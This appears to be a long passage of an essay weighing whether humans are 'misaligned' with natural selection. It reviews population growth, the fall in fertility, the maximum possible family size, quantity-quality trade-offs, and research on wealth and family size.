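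The population in this example grows for the first 106 generations, because the average is still above 1. With no limit on food or space, it reaches about a million times its starting size. Someone judging the species by its numbers would then call it a spectacular success, although the allele that will destroy it has already reached 64 per cent. TekhneMakre thought that his objection depended on the environment having a fixed capacity, and that selection comes closer to favouring totals while a species has room to grow. But in this example the harmful allele takes over even with unlimited room.

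This doesn't mean that humans carry such an allele. Cannell answered that alleles like this are rare in practice because selection also acts on larger units. A harmful gene that takes over a species may cause its extinction, so the surviving species should be those with defences against such genes. He cites the defences that cells have against transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. But selection within a species can also produce these defences. A gene drive, for instance, is a gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring, often while harming the carrier. Another commenter points out that any gene elsewhere in the genome that stops the drive will improve its own prospects, so defences can spread without any species dying out.

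Cannell also compared evolution with companies. He argues that most innovation in a large corporation may come from competition between its employees, but that the corporation still largely optimises for profit. The comparison works only as long as what gets employees promoted also makes money for the company. A salesman who wins promotion by offering ruinous discounts is like the harmful allele.

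Cannell and TekhneMakre really disagree about how much selection between species contributed to the design of humans. Such selection does happen, since some species have always left more descendant species than others, as another commenter pointed out in Cannell's defence. TekhneMakre thinks it contributed very little compared with selection among individuals, and is probably right. A species that lasts a million years, with 25-year generations, goes through 40,000 rounds of selection among its members but dies out only once. TekhneMakre adds that if we take an extreme result of a search and declare that the search was for that result all along, we make misalignment impossible by definition.

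### Where the growth came from

The human population grew over the last two centuries mainly because death rates fell, even as women had fewer children. *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (John Q, 2025) traces this history in a review of *After the Spike*, a book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso. Birth rates have fallen throughout the several hundred years for which reliable records exist. But from the eighteenth century, infant deaths fell so steeply that more children reached adulthood even though fewer were born.

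Demographers track this with the net reproduction rate, the number of surviving daughters per woman. A population with a rate above 1 will eventually grow. If women have six children each, three of them girls, and only one of the girls grows up, the rate is 1 and the population stays the same size. If women have only five children each but 84 per cent of their daughters survive, the rate is 2.5 × 0.84 = 2.1, and the population roughly doubles every generation. John Q gives 2.1 as the peak for the world, in the early 1960s. By then, child deaths in much of the world were low enough that further improvements could no longer make up for falling birth rates, so the rate was bound to drop. The number of births worldwide peaked in 2012.

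TekhneMakre treats population growth as a side effect of people developing technology for their own purposes. Technology gives them power over their surroundings, which for a while also leads to more copies of human DNA. He thinks we can see what people want only by looking at what they do once they no longer need those copies for something else. This explanation fits steam engines and synthetic fertiliser better than it fits vaccines and clean water. Parents badly want their children to live, and much of the fall in child deaths happened because people acted on that wish. Population growth is therefore partly a success for the proxies that selection gave us, in particular the love of one's own children.

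But those proxies have not kept birth rates up. Women had almost five children each on average in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*. The United Nations Population Fund now puts the world total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, at 2.2, according to the Philippine news report *UN agency* (2026). The lowest national and territorial rates in the UN data are 0.70 in Macao, 0.75 in Hong Kong and 0.76 in South Korea, according to StatisticsTimes. At the other end, women in Chad and Somalia have 5.9 children on average. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories at or below replacement level, home to more than 70 per cent of the world's people. Using a stricter test, Geruso and Spears's *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*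 (2026) finds that two-thirds of people live in countries with fewer than two children per two adults.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that world fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time, as of 2026 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They estimate a total fertility rate of 2.19 against a replacement level of 2.2, according to the Russian news report 360.ru's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже порога воспроизводства*. Their replacement level is higher than the usual 2.1 because more girls in poor countries die before they can have children.

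The exact date is uncertain because the gap is only a few hundredths of a child, which is less than the possible error in the data, as the two economists caution in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier put the date at 2023 in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. When women put off having children, the TFR also falls for a while below the number they will eventually have, so Geruso and Spears also look at births over whole lifetimes.

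The population will keep growing for decades because past growth has left many young people who have yet to become parents. Growth can therefore continue for a generation or more after couples stop replacing themselves. Of the 121 countries and territories with fertility at or below replacement, 58 will probably have more people in 2050 than now. These include India, Mexico and Nepal, where about a quarter of people are under 15.

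The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD, a sustainability think tank. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN does. John Q cites projections in which the population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. Projections that far out assume that birth rates will stay low, but natural selection could push them up again, because families that have more children pass on their genes and customs to more descendants.

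Cannell says that calling the growth "temporary" assumes that disaster is coming, and that only what has already happened counts as evidence. This is a fair reply to someone who predicts human extinction from AI and then uses the prediction to show that humans are misaligned. It doesn't answer the argument from birth rates, which measure what people are doing now. When more children survived and parents had more money to raise them, people had fewer children, for reasons that researchers still dispute.

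### Is lasting a long time enough?

Humanity's record can also be defended without counting genes. On this view, natural selection in the widest sense favours anything that comes into existence and lasts, including rocks, tools and ideas as well as genes. People may not have as many children as they could, but humanity has a decent chance of surviving for a very long time and spreading to other stars. By that standard, humans are doing remarkably well, even though the urges that brought them this far evolved for life in small bands of hunter-gatherers.

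TekhneMakre calls selection in this wide sense General Evolution, meaning the tendency of patterns that make themselves more common, such as organisms, genes or infectious ideas, to take over. He contrasts it with Lineage Evolution, the generation-by-generation selection among the ancestors of one species. He thinks only Lineage Evolution is relevant to the claim about humans, because it produced nearly all of their design.

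Critics of the existence argument say it brings back group selection, the idea that traits spread because they benefit the group or the species. Biologists accept that selection between groups can happen, but it is usually weak compared with selection between individuals. In the Price equation from the previous section, if every individual leaves twice as many offspring, both the covariance and the average double, so the change in the trait stays the same. The equation has no term for a population's size or survival, so the harmful allele in the table above would spread in the same way whether the species had a thousand years left or a million.

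The things we see around us are the things that have lasted, and someone could defend the existence argument as only this observation, not an account of how traits spread. But by that standard, nothing that has lasted can count as misaligned, and a granite boulder would be better aligned than any animal because it lasts longer.

Survival is also useful for almost any goal. People who care about music, scientific discovery or their friends will try to avoid extinction, because they need to be alive to enjoy any of these. If humanity is still around in a million years, it may be because people wanted to go on living, and they could have wanted that without caring at all about spreading their genes.

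## How far do people fall short of the most descendants they could have?

Applying TekhneMakre's attainable standard requires an estimate of the most children a person could have, and plausible estimates run from about ten to more than a thousand. A parent of two has reached about a fifth of the lowest estimate and less than 0.2% of the highest.

### Ten children or a thousand

Pregnancy, breastfeeding and menopause limit how many children a woman can bear. Demographers usually estimate the limit from populations that don't try to limit births. The standard example is the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, whose married women had about ten children each in the early twentieth century. Strassmann (2011) reports in *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* that ten is also the most common number of births for a woman among the Dogon, a farming people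 in Mali. When an American aid agency made condoms and cheap hormonal contraceptives available there in 2010, she writes, rural people had no interest in them. Ten is high even for people without contraception, since the average in traditional populations rarely exceeds eight births per woman, according to Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012) in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*.

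A man can father many children in the time one woman is pregnant, so the most children a man could have is much higher than the most a woman could have. Textbooks often cite Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727 and whom the Guinness Book of Records credits with 888 children. Some researchers doubted that this was physically possible, so Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) tested it with a computer simulation in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*. They started from a report by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited in 1704, when the emperor was 57, and credited him with 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. After adding the expected number of daughters, Oberzaucher and Grammer estimated that he fathered about 1,171 children in 32 years.

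The simulation gave the emperor a pool of 504 women, each at a random point in her menstrual cycle, and removed a woman from the pool for 18 months whenever she became pregnant. It allowed for miscarriages, child deaths and a religious ban on sex during menstruation. Because the chance of conceiving from a single act is uncertain, the simulation used three published models of it. With all these limits, the emperor needed to have sex between 0.83 and 1.63 times a day to father 1,171 children. At exactly once a day, he fathered that many only under the most favourable model, which rests on unusual data from soldiers' wives who saw their husbands on leave and from conceptions after rape. Under the other two models, he fathered roughly 300 to 800 children, depending on which limits applied.

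The simulation shows that the emperor could have had so many children, but the claim that he did still depends on Busnot. If Busnot was also right about the daughters, the emperor let midwives kill nearly half of his children, which makes the most famous case of prolific fatherhood a poor example of a man maximising his descendants. His harem was also much larger than he needed, since adding women beyond 65 to 110 produced no more children in the simulation. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that a harem of 500 may have served to keep women away from other men.

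Only a few men could reach such a ceiling at the same time. Every child has one father and one mother, so where there are equal numbers of men and women, the average man has as many children as the average woman. Moulay Ismail's 504 women had only about 2.3 children each. If all women had ten children, the average man would also have ten, and a man with a thousand would leave many others with none. The ceiling for a whole population is therefore close to the one for women.

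Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Judging by the simulation, probably no one could have had thousands before artificial insemination. Hundreds were possible, but many of those children would not have lived long. According to historians' figures in *The offspring sex ratio at birth in one of the largest human harems*, Fath-Ali Shah, a Qajar king of Persia, had 260 children, 159 of whom died before he did.

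Sperm donors can have more children than the rulers did. In 2023, a Dutch court barred a man from donating sperm after finding that he had fathered at least 550 children. DNA tests have identified more than 90 children of Donald Cline, an Indiana fertility doctor who secretly inseminated patients with his own sperm in the 1970s and 1980s.

Even these men could have had more children. In the comments on a forum essay, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that none of the fertility doctors he had read about had persuaded or bribed colleagues to use his sperm as well, or spent his savings on a dozen surrogate mothers. The essay's claim was withdrawn, partly because of this comment. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre likewise doesn't count Elon Musk, despite his many children, as someone trying hard to spread his genes.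 Nobody has come near a maximum that includes every possible scheme, so falling short of it can't distinguish people who want fitness a little from people who don't want it at all.

### Why the most births may not leave the most descendants

Parents have limited food and time, so the more children they have, the less they can give each one. Biologists call this the trade-off between the number of offspring and the investment in each. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) traces the idea in biology to the ornithologist David Lack. Lack proposed that selection favours the clutch size that matches the largest number of young the parents can feed on average. Before him, biologists had explained clutch size as the number of eggs a species needed to replace its dead.

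Lack tested his proposal by moving newly hatched chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. If parents already lay the best number of eggs, the broods left alone should produce the most survivors. Some later studies found this, but in others the enlarged broods produced more survivors. One reason parents might still lay fewer eggs is that birds breed more than once. Kestrels given extra chicks raised more young that season but were less likely to survive to breed again, so their lifetime fitness was lower. Biologists call an imaginary creature that reproduces at the maximum rate a "Darwinian demon", and Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that it would not succeed in the real world.

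Researchers can't randomly assign human babies to families, so they rely on surveys and birth records. Lawson and colleagues analysed 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers in 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. After adjusting for the mother's age, height, education and wealth, they found that each additional birth to a mother lowered each of her children's odds of reaching age five by 14 per cent. These odds, meaning the number of children who survived for each one who died, averaged 5.9.

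These two figures allow a rough calculation of the best family size. Suppose that the children of a mother with four births have the average odds of survival, 5.9. With eight births, the odds fall to 5.9 × 0.86⁴, or about 3.2, so each child has a 76 per cent chance of surviving.

| Births | Chance that each child reaches five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 76% | 6.1 |
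| 12 | 64% | 7.7 |
| 15 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 20 | 35% | 6.9 |

Another birth adds a child who may survive but slightly reduces the other children's chances of survival. In this example the gain and the loss balance at about 15 births, when the mother would expect to lose nearly half her children. Lawson and colleagues' full model gave similar results for Mali, the country with the lowest child survival. The number of surviving children peaked at around 14 births for tall, educated, well-off mothers in towns, and at around 19 for short, poor mothers in the countryside.

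The peaks are extrapolations, since fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than ten births. Some of the link between more births and more child deaths could also arise because parents have another baby after one dies. But when Lawson and colleagues adjusted for the number of younger siblings, each additional birth still lowered the odds of survival by 10 per cent. Women in all 27 countries had far fewer births than the model's optimum, although only 18 per cent of married women in the region used modern contraception. The shortfall in births is therefore not limited to rich countries. Lawson and colleagues suspect that the main limit is the bodily reserves a woman needs for pregnancy.

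The Dogon are the only people among whom researchers have found that the number of surviving children peaks within the normal range of family sizes. Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie reported in 2002 that Dogon women with about ten and a half births had the most children who lived to the age of ten, about 4.1, so roughly six in ten of their children died before that age. The study found that 83 per cent of women had a family size at or close to the best one. Each additional child in a Dogon family raised the odds of a child's death by 26 per cent, a much larger increase than the African surveys show. When Strassmann later followed 1,700 Dogon children, she found that siblings competed for resources and did not help one another grow up. Lawson and colleagues praise the 2002 study's methods but note that its sample was fairly small. If its result is right, most Dogon women have nearly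 as many surviving children as they could.

The evidence is more divided for the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari desert whose women traditionally left about four years between births. In 1986 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones used !Kung birth histories to test whether these gaps leave more surviving children. A woman with 20 fertile years could have ten births two years apart or five births four years apart. The shorter gap leaves more surviving children only if each child is more than half as likely to survive as it would be with the longer gap. Blurton Jones found that children born after short gaps were much more likely to die, which suggested that having fewer births did not leave women with fewer descendants.

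Later studies compared women's total number of births with their children's survival and found no such cost, even among the !Kung. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe one study in which !Kung people with more siblings also had more children. The researchers suggested that siblings share food and childcare and support one another in disputes. Comparisons between women can hide a real cost, though, because a healthy woman may both have more babies and keep more of them alive. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that before the demographic transition (the shift from high to low death and birth rates that accompanied industrialisation), very short gaps between births were dangerous, but more births generally still meant more surviving children.

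Having brothers can reduce how many children a man has where families pass on land or livestock. Borgerhoff Mulder and Mace each found that men with more brothers had fewer children in East African herding societies. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where families inherited land, but there was little such effect where families received land through government redistribution. Parents in these societies mostly responded by favouring some heirs over others rather than by having fewer children. For instance, some left everything to the eldest son and kept the others as backup heirs.

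### Do small modern families have more descendants later?

In rich countries almost every child survives, so a small family can't raise fitness by keeping more children alive. But parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six. If those two children became rich and had large families, their parents could end up with more great-grandchildren than the parents of six. Several biologists have built mathematical models in which this happens.

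In an early test, published in 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues interviewed men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, about their families. Men who grew up in small families did not have higher fitness than men who grew up in large ones. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) report in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* that the researchers recruited the men opportunistically at service stations, so the men may not have been typical of the city. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) concluded that modern conditions lead people to have fewer children, and to produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise fitness.

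Goodman and colleagues had much better data. They used Swedish national registers to trace the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The records covered all descendants born by the end of 2009, including some great-great-grandchildren. Counting only living descendants would have favoured families that had children young, so the researchers estimated how many more children each descendant could expect, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results. For example, a 30-year-old grandchild who could expect 1.2 more children would add 1.2 × 0.25, or 0.3.

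People with more children had a higher score across the whole range of family sizes, in both richer and poorer families. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. These Swedes had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have been best for their fitness. The number of children accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the score, and the number of grandchildren accounted for 94 per cent.

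People with few siblings had better school marks, were more likely to go to university, and earned more. Much of this social advantage lasted into the next two generations, though it grew weaker, and it was largest in families that were already well off. But the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and had no more children. People from families with seven or more children had slightly higher fitness scores, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, than people from families with one or two.

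This study covers only one region of a country with a generous welfare state, and it can't rule out that people who had many children differed in other ways that also gave them more descendants. But those differences would have to be very large to hide a benefit from small families, and studies of American military personnel and German doctors support the same conclusion. The best available evidence suggests that small modern families do not have more descendants in later generations than large ones. This is stronger evidence of a shortfall than any comparison with an emperor or a sperm donor, because it concerns a choice that ordinary couples had. A Swedish couple with two children could generally have left more descendants by having a third.

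The gap between how many children people could raise and how many they have has also widened, because the possible number has risen while the actual number has fallen. A Dogon woman with ten births can expect to raise about four children, while a Swedish woman with ten births today could expect to raise nearly all of them.

### Comparing lineages

Differences in family size multiply over generations. Suppose that everyone in one lineage has 1.4 children and everyone in another has 7, with equal survival and equal time between generations. After three generations, the first founder has 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, great-grandchildren, and the second has 7 × 7 × 7, or 343. The second founder therefore has 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times as many.

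Real lineages rarely differ this much for so long, because people from large families tend to have much closer to the average number of children. In the Swedish data, people from families of seven or more had barely more children than people from families of one or two. If the two founders had 1.4 and 7 children but all their descendants had 1.8, the founders would have about 4.5 and 22.7 great-grandchildren, still a fivefold difference.

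The time between generations also matters. Baldini (2015) argues in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* that lifetime number of children is the right measure of fitness only under strict conditions, which depend on whether and how population growth is limited. In a growing population, a lineage that has children earlier has an advantage because its members start reproducing sooner. Goodman and colleagues point out that in a shrinking population, a lineage with short generations may just approach extinction faster.

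A parent of two has far fewer children than the maximum possible, but still gains relative fitness wherever the average is below two, and the gain builds up over generations. Suppose a population of 1,000 adults averages 1.4 children per couple, and 100 of them belong to a group that always has two children per couple, marries within the group and passes on the habit. The other 900 must then average about 1.33 children per couple.

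| Generation | Two-child group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 267 | 27% |

The group never grows, and its couples have a fifth as many children as Hutterite couples had. Its share of the population still nearly triples in three generations because the number of people outside the group is falling.

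## Why did fertility fall as people grew richer?

Animals that find more food generally raise more young. People in rich countries have more food, safer homes and better medicine than the poor farmers they descend from, and nearly all their children survive, yet they have fewer children.

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the American demographer Daniel Vining challenged sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. He took its basic postulate to be that individuals use favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. But he found that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured aptitudes had fewer children. He called this discrepancy the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. In some groups the well-off did have more children, but Vining argued that the people in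 these groups had all had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were, unusually, rising.

Vining compared richer and poorer people in the same society. Whether a whole society has fewer children as it grows richer is a separate question, because rich couples could have more children than their poor neighbours while both groups had far fewer than their grandparents.

### The demographic transition

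Before the demographic transition, birth and death rates were both high, so populations grew slowly. Death rates fell first, and populations grew fast until birth rates fell too. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding variation in human fertility* that "demographic transition theory", despite its name, describes the change without explaining it. In their comparison, women averaged 6.1 children in 70 populations that did not deliberately limit births and 2.6 in 70 that did.

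Fertility decline took generations in Europe but only decades in much of Asia and Latin America. In Bangladesh, the total fertility rate fell from 6.9 births per woman in 1970 to 2.0 in 2019 (Lam 2021, *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health*).

Extra energy makes conception easier, as Sear and colleagues explain, so changes in women's bodies don't explain why fertility fell as people grew richer. The worst-fed populations today have the highest fertility. People in richer societies must be doing something that more than cancels the effect of better food.

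### What human behavioral ecologists proposed

Human behavioral ecologists study whether people's behaviour varies with circumstances in ways that raise fitness. In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder sorted ideas about low fertility from this and neighbouring fields into three hypotheses. The first is that small families raise fitness in the long run, because a few well-prepared children do better than many badly prepared ones. The second is that small families spread by imitation, whatever their effect on fitness. The third is that they result from minds that evolved for conditions that no longer exist. The Swedish register data that Goodman and colleagues used are strong evidence against the first hypothesis, since small families there had richer descendants but not more of them.

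Hillard Kaplan, who had led the Albuquerque study, published a theory in 1996 of why parents might still prefer small families. It concerns embodied capital, the strength, skill and knowledge that a person acquires through other people's care and teaching. Kaplan argued that among hunter-gatherers, extra investment in a child soon stops making much difference to how productive the child will be as an adult. In a wage economy, more schooling keeps raising a child's earnings for much longer, especially if the parents are well educated. He suggested that people evolved to notice when further investment in a child brings little return, and that this determines how many children they have.

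Suppose parents spend on each child until more spending would hardly help, and have as many children as they can afford at that level of spending. The following numbers are invented.

| Parents | Resources | Spending per child before returns drop | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Luckier hunter-gatherers | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Factory workers | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Graduates | 30 | 15 | 2 |

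All four families follow the same rule. Among the hunter-gatherers, more resources mean more children. The graduates have twice the factory workers' resources but fewer children, because each of their children can absorb three times as much. The rule would have raised fitness when a more productive adult could feed more surviving children. But the graduates could raise six children by spending as little on each as the factory workers do, and nearly all six would grow up and could have families of their own. Kaplan found no fitness advantage for small families in Albuquerque, so he regarded modern low fertility as the result of a psychology that used to raise fitness and no longer does.

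Economists have a similar theory, without reference to evolution, in which parents trade off the number of children against the "quality" of each. Many demographers also argued that farming parents had large families because children were useful workers. Kaplan tested this in societies where fertility had not yet fallen and concluded that children never gave back as much as their parents had given them, though other researchers disagree. If he is right, parents were already giving more than they got back, and the loss of child labour only widened the gap.

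Mary Shenk and colleagues later added status to Kaplan's theory. In their mathematical model, parents invest in a child's skills and social rank, and both investments lower fertility. The effect is strongest where inequality is high and competition for status is intense. Because rank is relative, parents can all invest more in it and have fewer children without improving their children's ranks.

Another group of theories attributes the fall to better child survival. When children often die, parents who want a certain number of heirs must have extra births as insurance. Suppose a couple want to be at least 95 per cent sure that at least two children will grow up. If each child has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, they need eight births and will raise four children on average. If each has a 95 per cent chance, they need three births and will raise 2.85 on average. Better survival can therefore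 reduce both births and the number of surviving children. But it can't push the average below the two the couple wanted, so it can't explain why couples in many countries now average fewer than two.

It is also hard to tell whether falling child deaths lower birth rates or the reverse. Child deaths usually fall first, but *Relationships between infant mortality, birth spacing and fertility in Matlab, Bangladesh* notes that high fertility and short gaps between births also increase child deaths. Smaller families may therefore be part of the reason more children survive.

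The anthropologist Paul Turke emphasised the loss of help from relatives. Human mothers can have a baby every two to four years, while chimpanzees and gorillas wait four or five years and orangutans about eight. One likely reason is that grandparents, siblings and other kin have always helped to feed and look after children. Industrial jobs drew people away from their families, leaving parents to raise their children alone. Turke's theory predicts that couples who live far from their relatives will have fewer children than couples with the same income who live near theirs.

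Kaplan's theory is an example of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that raised fitness in past conditions no longer does so. But mismatch alone predicts only that people will fail to maximise fitness, not that they will have two children rather than twelve, so an explanation must also identify the trait and the change that stopped it from raising fitness. Some evolutionary psychologists consider mismatch so likely that they see little point in counting modern people's children. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, reply that a complete evolutionary analysis needs these counts, because without them nobody could show that modern behaviour is maladaptive.

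### A test in Bangladesh

Parents may respond to school costs, falling child deaths and changing customs all at once, so the theories are hard to separate. Shenk, Towner and colleagues tried to separate them in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh (*A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility*, 2013). According to the journalist Naimul Haq, researchers there have kept a population register since 1966, and births per woman fell from 6.7 to 2.6. Live Science reported that Shenk's team interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years.

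Shenk and colleagues' 2010 survey covered 64 variables, which let them compare three kinds of model. Risk models use child deaths and other dangers to predict family size. Economic models use the costs and benefits of investing in children, and cultural models use the spread of small-family norms from elites to everyone else. Comparisons like this generally score a model higher for fitting the data and lower for using many variables, so they can rank explanations that could all be partly true. Economic models best explained both the total number of births and the number of surviving children. The team also found that the explanations worked together, so more than one cause was probably involved.

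This supports Kaplan's mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism raises fitness, since the same economic factors also predicted who had fewer *surviving* children. The comparison is also better at explaining why one woman in Matlab had more children than another than why nearly all of them had fewer than their mothers. Infant mortality there was close to 200 per 1,000 births during the epidemics of the 1960s and 1970s and is now about 25, according to *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior*. A change that affected everyone could have greatly lowered fertility while explaining little of the difference between neighbours.

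Schooling is also hard to classify as an economic or a cultural cause, because it can both raise the return on investing in children and introduce girls to new ideas about family size. Shenk told Haq that her results favoured education and economic development as ways to reduce fertility, but Live Science listed women's education among the cultural explanations.

Government programmes may have mattered too. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* attributes the country's decline largely to family planning services, which began in the 1960s. The share of women using contraception rose from 5 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 2017–18. Fertility fell from 6.3 to 3.3 births per woman between 1975 and the end of the century, although the economy developed little at first, so growing wealth hardly explains the fall. The economists de Silva and Tenreyro argue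 that population control policies probably played a central role in the worldwide decline of recent decades. That may be true of those decades, but much of Europe's decline happened before any government had such a policy.

### Do richer people have fewer children than their neighbours?

Vining's claim about richer and poorer people has held up less well than the puzzle about whole societies. In *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, Nettle and Pollet (2008) compared take-home pay with number of children, using a study of everyone born in Britain in one week of March 1958. Of the 17,416 babies, 11,939 were still taking part at age 46, when nearly all of them had finished having children.

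Men who earned more had more children, and women who earned more had fewer. The standardised slope was +0.10 for men and −0.18 for women, so a man whose income was one standard deviation above average had about a tenth of a standard deviation more children than average. (Nettle and Pollet used the logarithm of income so that a few very high earners would not dominate the result.) Both links are weak. Squaring the slopes gives the share of the variation in number of children that income accounts for, which is about 1 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women.

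Richer men had more children because fewer of them were childless. When Nettle and Pollet left out men without children, income no longer made a significant difference. Men with 2.7 times the income had 57 per cent lower odds of being childless and 73 per cent lower odds of never having married. Poor men probably find it harder to attract a partner, though something else, such as bad health, could both lower a man's pay and keep him single. Among women, higher earners had fewer children, but this may be partly because mothers often work fewer hours and so earn less. The analysis also left out people without earnings, including homemakers.

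These people had their children after the period that Vining considered exceptional, so, at least for men, he was wrong to say that the positive link existed only then. Nettle and Pollet note that he had included people who were still having children, which undercounts the children of those who start late. They also compared societies, and found that the average slope for men was 0.13 in Britain, Sweden and the United States, 0.24 in farming populations in Europe and North America before industrialisation, and 0.63 among two Kenyan peoples in which rich men can marry several wives. Wealth still brings men more children in industrial societies, but the effect is much smaller than it used to be.

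Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, found a similar pattern in an American survey that followed people born between 1957 and 1964. Men with higher income and more assets had more surviving children. Women with higher income tended to have fewer, but women with more assets were more likely to have more. This fits the idea that earning an income takes time a woman could spend raising children, while owning assets doesn't. Among white Americans, families with two children were about twice as common as they would have been if everyone had the same underlying rate of reproduction and family sizes differed only by chance. When most people have about two children, whether by preference or because of social norms, money can't make much difference to family size.

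Other researchers have used the same survey and reached somewhat different results, partly because they included different people. Stulp and colleagues, for example, left out anyone who had been in prison, and they doubt that a definitive analysis is possible. Women in their sample also reported 7 per cent more surviving children than men did, probably because some fathers did not know about or did not mention all their children. If poorer men underreported their children more often, the data would exaggerate the advantage of rich men. Nettle and Pollet's British data have a similar gap, with 1.83 children per woman and 1.66 per man.

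In their review *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, Stulp and Barrett (2016) concluded that wealth and fertility are still mostly positively related in industrial societies, especially among men, when researchers follow the same people over time. But they warned that this doesn't mean people are having as many children as they could.

Poorer countries that went through the transition more recently fit Vining's description more closely. Vogl (2013), in *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development*, studied survey data from 48 developing countries. Before 1960, children from large families had richer parents and more schooling than other children, but by the end of the century they had poorer parents and less schooling. Rising education among parents accounted for half of this reversal, while changes in national income, women's work and health did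 not explain it. Among British men, those who earned more had more children within each educational group, but the most educated men were more likely to be childless than the least educated. As a country grows richer, people stay in school longer, and this can lower the average family size even if a higher salary makes a man more likely to become a father.

### How much of the fall could have raised fitness?

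The strongest argument that lower fertility was a fitness-raising response is that parents no longer need so many births to raise the same number of children. In Bangladesh, fertility fell from 6.9 births per woman in 1970 to 2.0 now. Suppose that three in four children born in 1970 grew up and that 97 in 100 do now. A woman with 6.9 births would then have raised about 5.2 children, and a woman today would need only 5.3 births to raise as many. Better survival could therefore explain a fall from 6.9 to 5.3, which is about a third of the actual fall. If only 60 per cent of children grew up in 1970, it could explain a little over half.

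Fewer births also protect mothers' health, and where families divide land among their sons, having fewer heirs may sometimes raise fitness. But most of the remaining fall could have raised fitness only if children from small families had many more descendants of their own, and the Swedish evidence suggests they didn't. In rich countries, the more recent fall from about two children to 1.5 or fewer can't be a response to better survival, because child deaths were already rare.

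Sear and colleagues similarly think that even a very complex model of fitness maximisation is unlikely to explain today's low fertility, and that researchers should look more closely at psychology and culture. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, sound more confident, writing that their field has provided solutions to the apparent paradox of the demographic transition. The two views are compatible if a solution means explaining which evolved tendencies make parents choose small families, but not if it means showing that small families raise fitness, which the evidence doesn't support. A 2022 study of Chilean women, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, treats the risk, economic and cultural explanations as complementary factors whose importance varies by place.

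### Has wealth revived forager habits?

Kaj Sotala doesn't think the decline shows any break with what selection favoured. He argues that people limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do, because children are a burden to foragers for many years, while farmers can put them to work. Sotala also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to forager ways. If so, people still weigh children against their other desires as they evolved to do, and modern life leads them to choose small families.

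Sotala is right that family size has long depended on circumstances and that parents have long had some control over it. Sear and colleagues describe research in the Gambia in which couples spaced births to protect the health of mother and child. But they also report a study by Daniel Hruschka and Oskar Burger suggesting that most differences in family size within high-fertility societies come from the random timing of births. Women in low-fertility societies, by contrast, seem to aim for a particular number of children. This suggests that choosing a family size in advance may be fairly new.

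The idea that wealth revives forager habits could perhaps explain why people in rich countries have fewer children than farmers did, but not why they have too few to replace themselves. !Kung women could have about five children, even with long gaps between births and the need to carry small children and food over long distances, a burden that couples with cars don't have. Any forager population that lasted for thousands of years must have raised an average of about two surviving children per couple, which is more than couples in most rich countries have now.

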